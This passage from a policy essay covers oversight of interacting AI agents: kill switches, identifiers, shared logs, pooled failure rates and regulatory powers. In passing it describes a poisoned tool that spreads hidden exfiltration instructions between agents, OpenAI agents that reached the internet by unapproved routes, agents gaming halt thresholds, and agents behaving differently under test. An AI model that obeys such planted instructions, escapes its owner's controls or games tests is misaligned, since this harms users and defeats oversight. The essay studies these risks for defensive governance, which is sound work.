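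Under the final version, firms should also set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports. This version drops earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

Approval triggers are a reasonable control on one firm, but they could recreate the problem of 2010. Suppose 20 firms each tell their agents to ask a person before buying any share that has fallen 5 per cent in a few minutes. In a sudden fall, all 20 agents would stop buying at the same time and wait for an answer. A supervisor who inspected the firms one by one would find a good control at each. Someone would have to compare the triggers across firms to see the danger, and perhaps then ask some firms to set theirs differently.

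Breeden says it is "unlikely to be realistic" for a person to approve everything agents do. Her position is compatible with the FSB's as long as firms ask for human approval only in the riskiest cases, but in a fast-moving market, many risky cases may arise in the same minute.

### An economist's case against relying on kill switches

Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier is more sceptical of halts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper he presented to central bankers at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argues that AI agents create *asymmetric understanding*, in which they can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or predict them. When people deal with each other, one side may know more facts, but the other could understand those facts if told them. An AI agent may base its decisions on patterns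 that it can't translate into human concepts.

He writes that circuit breakers and kill switches are "partly an illusion" in such a world. He would prefer to divide markets into segments, so that people could fall back on one where humans still trade with each other.

His paper is a working outline about an extreme scenario, and he calls its policy ideas speculative. The record of trading halts only partly supports his doubts. In 2010, the CME's software didn't need to understand the programs it paused. But those programs had not learned to plan around the pause. An agent that knows the threshold might sell just before the market reaches it, or learn that pushing the price to the threshold is profitable. The absence of a clear magnet effect in March 2020 is reassuring about the traders of that time, but it doesn't show how agents that may be much better at exploiting thresholds would behave.

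His argument applies more directly to records. He points out that engineers can record all of a neural network's inputs and outputs and still be unable to explain its decision. The Consolidated Audit Trail would show which agent sold first and which ones followed, but not why they all sold. In 2010, regulators could at least ask the firms, but a firm whose agent runs on a neural network might not be able to answer.

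Dividing markets into segments can also keep out buyers. On 6 May 2010, a barrier between futures and shares would have stopped the selling from spreading to shares. But it would also have shut out the traders who were buying E-minis and selling shares, and their purchases helped to absorb the fund's sale.

### Which of these conditions exist outside finance

Regulators could build this system on existing practices because exchanges had admitted members, kept records and cancelled bad trades long before computers did the trading. Most of these practices are absent where AI agents meet on the open internet.

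| Condition | On an exchange | Among agents on the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Known participants | Only approved firms can connect, and they answer for their customers' orders | Anyone can launch an agent under any name |
| Few meeting places | A limited number of venues, all supervised | Any site, file or inbox that an agent can write to |
| A common clock | Firms synchronise their clocks to a standard | Each operator keeps its own logs, if any |
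| A shared warning sign | The price | None that fits every task |
| Power to halt everyone | The exchanges, under rules set in advance | None; each operator can stop only its own agents |

Trading can also be paused with little damage. An investor can usually wait 15 minutes to sell a share, and exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices. Pausing the two ambulance dispatchers for that long would put patients at risk.

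A network run by one company, or a marketplace with common rules, is closer to an exchange because someone can require identifiers, matching logs and halts. Exchanges' methods could work there with fairly modest changes, and some proposals for AI agents already draw on them.

A warning sign would be harder to find for AI agents. A sudden 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 is reason enough to halt trading, whatever the cause, but a sudden rise in messages between agents may only mean that they are busy. A message count would have worked as an alarm for OpenAI's isolated test agents, but for agents that are supposed to talk to each other, someone would first have to measure how many messages they normally send.

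## Proposals for seeing and stopping harmful interactions

Stock exchanges can identify traders, combine their records and halt trading because firms must accept these powers before they can trade. Several organisations want similar arrangements for AI agents. They have worked out in some detail how to identify agents and record their interactions, but have paid much less attention to who could order several companies to stop their agents.

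### From a workshop in Paris to recommendations for Brussels

The broadest plan is the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo of 2 September 2026. The Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems, wrote it after a workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The memo covers five areas:

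- **Identify:** standard agent identifiers and registers of models, so that investigators can establish who is responsible.
- **Evaluate:** tests in which agents deal with other systems, covering conflict, collusion and hostile influence.
- **Monitor:** continuous monitoring, with automated containment that works as fast as the agents do.
- **Report:** ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
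- **Incentivise:** liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards that reward careful behaviour.

The memo is not binding. Who should carry out each action was still a topic for discussion at the Cooperative AI Foundation's online seminar eight days later, according to the Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026).

Two of the Foundation's staff had made a similar case a year earlier. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) compare agents with ships, whose tracking systems let others see their position, speed and owner. The comparison fits an agent that a known company runs for months better than it fits short-lived agents, because an operator can launch a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon.

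Nugteren covers much of the same ground for the EU, but names a body to lead each of her nine recommendations.

| Recommendation | Who would lead |
|---|---|
| 1. Consider adding agents above a certain level of autonomy or capability to the AI Act's high-risk list | European Commission |
| 2. Require tests of interaction where agents will foreseeably meet others, including tests with several providers | European Commission |
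| 3. Support standards for identifiers, authentication and logging across providers | European standards bodies |
| 4. Make providers document how their agents behave when competing and cooperating, and admit where they have not tested this | European Commission |
| 5. Tell users when several agents contributed to a result | European Commission |
| 6. Give buyers templates for requesting identifiers, safeguards and logs | AI Office and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
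| 7. Issue guidance on investigations that involve several companies | European Commission and AI Office |
| 8. Let users, researchers and civil society report suspected incidents | AI Office, with member states |
| 9. Build expertise on interacting agents and coordinate with other regulators | AI Office, European Commission and member states |

Nugteren expects the EU to carry out these recommendations through guidance, technical standards and more expertise at the AI Office. That would be quicker than passing a new law, but it would not create a new power to halt an interaction. Her first recommendation could still extend an existing power. If the Commission put more agents on the high-risk list, national authorities could order changes to them even when they complied with the Act.

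Nugteren's brief and the Foundation's memo both propose identifiers, joint tests and better reporting. Marta Bieńkiewicz, the Foundation's policy manager, reviewed the brief, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent sources.

Nugteren takes many of her technical ideas from *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues. These ideas include a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent and activity logs that an auditor can check. Nugteren also suggests that independent certifiers could confirm which tools an agent can use and how it handles data. A company could then check an unfamiliar agent before dealing with it.

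Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Nugteren notes that the framework recognises risks that arise between agents, including mistakes that spread quickly from one to the next. Reid and colleagues draw on it when they advise companies that share an environment to jointly map which data their agents will exchange.

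In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on identifiers. In February 2026, it released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper drew more than 600 responses, which have shaped plans for a demonstration project, according to Identiverse's conference announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

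| Source | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, logging and incident reports, provider by provider | Law, with the high-risk rules postponed |
| Singapore's framework | Guidance for organisations that use agents | Voluntary |
| NIST | A concept paper and a planned demonstration | Proposed; the resulting guide would be voluntary |
| Chan and colleagues | Technical designs for identifiers and logs | Proposed |
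| Nugteren | Nine recommendations to EU bodies | Proposed |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Five areas for action | Proposed |

### What an identifier can and cannot prove

Agents need identifiers partly because they are bad at judging strangers by their behaviour. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest. The deceivers won 70 per cent of games, although the two sides are roughly balanced when competent humans play.

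The book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity record state which running program it is, what it is allowed to do, who owns it, which version it is, and how far others should trust it. On DseWiki, the owner's name would have led the moderator to OpenAI, and the version could have helped OpenAI find the agents.

NIST is still asking more basic questions, including whether an identifier should stay the same or change with every task, whether it should belong to a piece of software, a machine or an organisation, and how to issue, update and withdraw the cryptographic keys that prove it. The planned demonstration covers agents in business settings and should lead to a practical guide, according to *Shaping the future of AI security* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. That will help companies manage their own agents more than it will help outsiders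 who encounter those agents online.

Payment networks are further ahead. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay began in Australia in January 2026. Customers of two large banks can authorise an agent to buy things with their card, and the shop, its bank and the customer's bank can tell that an agent made the purchase. This works because a payment network can refuse transactions that break its rules, a control that a wiki anyone can edit lacks.

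An identifier also doesn't show whether an agent is honest or working properly, and an agent that escapes its owner's controls may not carry one. The safest arrangement is for the owner's network to attach the identifier to everything its agents send, so that the agents can't leave it off. But OpenAI's agents got onto the internet by routes OpenAI had not approved, so an identifier attached at the approved exit would not have covered their traffic. In a case like that, investigators would have to trace the traffic through the cloud company that carried it.

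### Joining two halves of a log

Reid and colleagues describe a system in which each company records its own agents' actions, so companies don't have to send all their logs to a central database. The company *signs* the record by adding a cryptographic mark that only it can produce but anyone can check. If it immediately gives the other side a copy of the signature, it can't later substitute a different record without being caught, though the signature doesn't prove that the original record is true.

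To join the logs, both companies need to record each message under the same number and synchronize their clocks, as US brokers already must. Investigators of the ambulance death could then read the whole exchange in order. If Birch's log lacked a message that Alder's log showed as delivered, they would know to investigate that message.

When each agent hands a job to the next, an investigator can reconstruct what happened by following the record from start to finish. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates a *mesh*, in which any agent can contact any other, as the hardest arrangement to audit. Signed logs would show which agent sent each message in a mesh, but the decisive message would still be hard to find among thousands.

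### Joint tests and reports from outsiders

A joint test environment is a closed copy of a market or service where companies' agents can meet without affecting real customers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* recommends testing several interacting agents this way. Reid and colleagues suggest that a shared platform could require such tests for membership. The host could run each agent as a sealed service, so that competitors see its messages but not its instructions.

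The host of a joint test also has to vary the conditions, especially by making things scarce. If Alder and Birch had tested their dispatchers together on an evening with plenty of free ambulances, everything would have worked. Reid and colleagues also warn that an agent may behave differently in a test than in real use, and that results go out of date. For example, a booking agent that does well against a handful of rivals may face dozens six months later.

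Outsiders can notice problems that no test covered. Nugteren wants the AI Office to accept "substantiated notifications" from users, researchers and civil society. For this to help with interactions, people should be able to report a problem without identifying a breach of the law. The paramedic in the ambulance example and DseWiki's moderator could then report what they had noticed.

For incidents involving several companies, Nugteren proposes guidance on when the companies must investigate together, the minimum they should share, and what the AI Office should do if an incident spans several countries. She would first use voluntary pilots to test rules on publishing the findings. OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated together without such guidance, but both wanted to find the intruder. A company that expects a lawsuit may be less cooperative.

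A working system that combined these proposals might divide the tasks like this:

| Record | Who makes it | Who may read it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of identifiers | A platform, payment network or other issuer | Anyone can check that an identifier is valid; only the issuer and investigators see the owner's details | At first contact |
| Interaction log | Each company, for its own agents | The company, and investigators after an incident | Within days of a request |
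| Failure rates | Each company | Whoever pools them | Every week |
| Joint test results | The host of the test | The participants and the regulator | Before launch and after major updates |
| Outside reports | Users, researchers and others | The regulator, which alerts the companies involved | On arrival |

### A rise too small for one company to notice

Pooling failure rates can reveal a problem that looks like chance to every company. Suppose 100 companies use agents that deal with outsiders, and each company's weekly failure rate normally varies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. One week, a bad interaction raises every company's rate by 2 points. None of them has much reason to investigate, because chance alone produces a rise at least that large in about one week in four.

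If the companies' normal variations are independent, they mostly cancel out when someone averages the 100 rates. The standard deviation of the average is

3 / √100 = 0.3

so a rise of 2 points is now more than six times the normal variation. Chance would almost never produce it. Each company has to share only one number a week, with no messages or customers' names.

Real variations are rarely independent. A holiday rush or an outage at a shared cloud provider can raise many companies' failure rates at once, and averaging doesn't remove variation that they have in common. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two companies' rates and *n* is the number of companies, the standard deviation of the average becomes

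3 × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

For 100 companies, this gives:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the average | The 2-point rise as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 6.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.42 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.13 | 0.9 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 weakens the signal so much that chance would produce a similar rise about once a year. Recruiting more companies would hardly help, because even with a million of them, the rise would be only 2.1 times the normal variation.

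A better remedy is to collect two failure rates from each company, one for jobs that involved outside agents and one for jobs that didn't. A holiday rush should raise both, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the shared variation. Comparing the rates can also help identify the cause, since a faulty model update would probably raise both, whereas a problem between companies' agents should mainly raise the first.

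Pooling is poor at finding harm that affects only a few companies. If the failure rate rose by 2 points at two of the 100 companies, the average would rise by 0.04 points, which nobody would notice. For a case like the two ambulance services, investigators would need the actual logs.

### Five powers an authority would need

Reid and colleagues identify problems that no company or voluntary group can solve, but leave the legal response to lawyers and regulators. The cases so far suggest an authority would need at least the five powers below. None of the laws discussed earlier provides all five for AI agents. The time limits are only illustrations.

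| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | A credible report that agents with different owners contributed to serious harm or a near miss | The regulator | 30 days, renewable once | To a court, but the firms keep the records in the meantime |
| Compel records from several firms at once | Reasonable grounds to believe that the firms' agents interacted before the harm | The regulator | 10 days to reply, or 24 hours if the harm is continuing | To a court, which can keep disputed records sealed until it rules |
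| Temporarily halt contact across firms | Serious harm, under way or imminent, that no single owner can stop | A named senior official | 24 hours; a judge can extend it to 7 days | A hearing within 24 hours |
| Impose lasting conditions without proving fault | A published finding of serious, continuing harm that milder measures can't fix | The regulator, after consulting the firms | 2 years, unless renewed after a review | A full appeal before the conditions take effect |
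| Act across borders | Agents, records or victims in another country, and harm above an agreed threshold | The authority where the firm or its servers are | Same day for preserving evidence, 72 hours for other requests | To the courts of the country that enforces the order |

**Preserving evidence** is the least intrusive power because a firm only has to keep what it already has, so the threshold for using it can be low enough to include near misses. This power would have stopped Birch from deleting its log or changing its agent before anyone asked about the death.

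The regulator should be able to **compel records** from a firm without suspecting it of wrongdoing. Birch had no reason to think its agent was involved, yet its log contained half the explanation. The regulator should send every firm the same request, covering the same period, so that the answers can be combined. Germany's stalled fuel case suggests that the statute should specify that these requests are binding and that they also apply to firms outside the affected market. For AI agents, such firms would include cloud hosts, payment networks and tool suppliers.

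**A temporary halt** is the most dangerous power. Switching off both ambulance dispatchers could kill more people than the fault did. The authority should therefore be able to block one kind of contact between agents while leaving them running. For instance, it could order both dispatchers to ignore each other's promises but keep sending out their own vehicles. Operators of essential services should also prepare and test a fallback.

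Some markets may move too quickly for even a fast official to intervene. Reid and colleagues describe a market with a few large energy or insurance sellers, where many customers use AI agents to find the best deal. When one seller cuts its price slightly, most of the agents switch to it. That seller then raises its price to cope with the demand, the agents all move to the next seller, and the cycle repeats. The marketplace could require a delay before each switch takes effect, or pause switching when too many customers move at once. A regulator could approve the threshold for a pause in advance, as the SEC does for trading halts, and the law could protect an operator that applies it in good faith.

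**Lasting conditions** would deal with harm that continues even though everyone follows the rules. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) distinguishes criminal or otherwise unlawful behaviour by AI agents from *deviant* behaviour, which departs from what people expect of a properly working system. Its example of deviance is two agents that distort prices in an online market without clearly breaking a law. Fines would be unfair here, but an authority could require a cooling-off period before agents' deals become final. The authority would have to prove the harm but not anyone's guilt, as with Germany's section 32f and the UK's market investigations. A firm would face a penalty only if it disobeyed the requirement.

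**Acting across borders** requires countries to agree on which incidents are serious enough to justify it. Schwab, Gomez and colleagues argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that governments can design thresholds to identify incidents that take several countries to contain. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz suggest building on the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the Hiroshima AI Process, in which governments coordinate their approach to AI. Neither would help much during an incident unless each country had already named an office that could receive a request and act on it.

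### Agents with no common owner or platform

These powers work best when someone runs the platform where the agents interact. Reid and colleagues imagine an attacker who tampers with a popular tool, such as a market-data feed, in a public directory. The tool still returns correct data but adds hidden instructions, for example to send a copy of the agent's working material to another address. Agents that summarise the data for others pass the instructions on. Within hours, agents at dozens of unconnected organisations are following the instructions.

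The directory's operator could remove the tool without knowing who owned any of the agents. A preservation order would prevent its list of connections from being deleted, and records requested from the companies on that list would show how far the instructions had spread. But removing the tool would not remove the instructions that agents had already copied into emails and reports, and no one is responsible for coordinating the cleanup across the companies and platforms involved. A law could name a coordinator and protect operators that help, but those operators would still have to build the technical means.

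Some tools may have no person ready to answer an order. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute on tools that use a common standard for connecting to agents. The share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. Somebody still operates the servers these tools run on, so an authority may have to direct its order to the hosting company.

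Reid and colleagues list other gaps that no existing organisation can fill on the open internet. One is the lack of a trusted issuer of identifiers for agents. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, began issuing certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the right site. Technical standards for agents exist, but no one has the funding and standing to run an equivalent service. Withdrawing an identifier is also difficult, because the issuer can't notify everyone who might rely on it. Current systems instead use credentials that expire quickly, which don't suit an agent that runs for months.

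A reputation system that a single owner can't manipulate is also missing. An agent could register under many names and use them all to recommend itself, so the system would need to know which names belong to the same owner. Monitoring also has no obvious operator, because no platform handles all the participants' interactions and can measure what they do as a group.

Moltbook, the social network for agents, falls between a supervised market and the open internet. It launched in late January 2026, and people can post only through AI assistants, according to *Agents in the Wild* (2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents.

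Moltbook's posts are public, so anyone can read what its agents say to each other. *MoltNet* (2026) follows 148,000 agents over a month. The agents objected when others broke a community's conventions, and hostile early posts led to more conflict in later replies, but agents usually withdrew from arguments instead of escalating them. *Agents in the Wild* describes much of the agents' apparent social life as an illusion. These papers show that outsiders can study a large population of agents when the record is open, but they don't establish that Moltbook's agents have caused serious harm together.

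It is much less clear who is behind the posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* treats all the participants as AI agents, but a security flaw makes that hard to rely on. The security company Wiz found the flaw and titled its account "Hacking Moltbook: The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the flaw exposed sensitive internal data, and recommends caution in interpreting activity on the site. Such flaws would also undermine a register of agents, which is useful only if its operator keeps the keys safe.

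Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026). As the owner, Meta can suspend accounts or close the site, so an authority would at least know whom to contact. But Meta can't switch off the assistants that post there, and they could continue interacting elsewhere.

### Agents that never register

A rule that every agent must carry an identifier would be easy to break and hard to enforce. The people most likely to cause trouble are the least likely to register their agents. An agent can also pose as a human visitor, and Reid and colleagues note that capable agents increasingly pass the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

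Requiring identifiers for the actions that matter most, at points where someone already checks identity, would be more practical. An unregistered agent could read a public web page but not make a payment, rent a cloud server or publish a tool in a large directory. Criminals could still use stolen identities, but the ambulance services and the companies in the caterer's supply chain were not trying to hide. Identifiers and matching logs would help with accidents like theirs even if many other agents stayed outside the system.

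### Surveillance, trade secrets and cost

A complete record of messages between agents would reveal a lot about their users. A shopping agent's messages might show that its user is pregnant or in debt. The risk is greatest with *proof of personhood*, one of the options Reid and colleagues consider, which would give each person a single root credential for all their agents. Anyone who obtained the register of these credentials could connect a person's dealings across many sites. Reid and colleagues also say that such checks often depend on official documents and are hard to use on a large scale.

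The damage would be smaller if each company kept its own logs, or if outsiders saw a code instead of the owner's name. The US audit trail for share trading now does something similar for individual investors. Reid and colleagues describe software that gives an agent placeholders for a customer's name or date of birth and inserts the real details only when an authorised recipient needs them. The log could then contain the placeholders. Personal agents that do nothing risky may not need lasting logs, and Nugteren accepts that how detailed logs are and how long they are kept should depend on the risk.

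Trade secrets are less of an obstacle than companies may claim. An interaction log mostly contains messages the other company has already received. An agent's private instructions are more sensitive, but investigators would need them only after an incident, and a court could keep them from competitors. A company's failure rate could also embarrass it, so whoever pools the rates should publish only the average.

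Storing the messages is cheap. If a company's agents exchange a million messages a day at 2 kilobytes each, six months of them take up about 360 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The larger costs are getting many companies to use the same format and paying people to protect and analyse the records. The audit trail for US share trading went far over its planned cost even though its participants already kept detailed records. Reid and colleagues warn that agent suppliers may adopt incompatible standards, which would raise the cost further.

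### Is there enough interaction to regulate?

Most companies don't yet need elaborate controls. Reid and colleagues found in their consultations that agents dealing with the public usually have narrow tasks, such as reading claim forms or answering questions from a handbook. When one agent hands over to another, it typically passes on the whole original request, which makes misunderstandings unlikely.

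Reid and colleagues nevertheless want work on shared infrastructure to start now, because they predict it will be much harder to add once many agents are in use. But standards written too early could lock in the wrong design, so Nugteren wants pilots before binding rules.

A more basic objection is that interaction only amplifies risks that governments should be tackling anyway. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, could support this view. The five risks with the most severe expected harm over the next five years were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. None of these is specifically about AI systems acting on each other.

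But the categories overlap. If hundreds of agents attacked a company together, an expert could reasonably count it as a cyberattack, so the ranking doesn't show how much of each risk comes from interaction. The experts also gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. The survey predates the attack on Hugging Face.

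If the objection is right, better tests of single models should come first, since they would prevent many failures from spreading. But investigators would still need both companies' records to trace amplified failures, and someone would have to stop any that spread beyond one owner's agents. The case for preservation orders and a channel for outside reports is therefore strong even if new kinds of failure are rare. Universal identifiers and permanent monitoring cost much more and are more intrusive, so justifying them requires better evidence that agents from different companies often harm people together.
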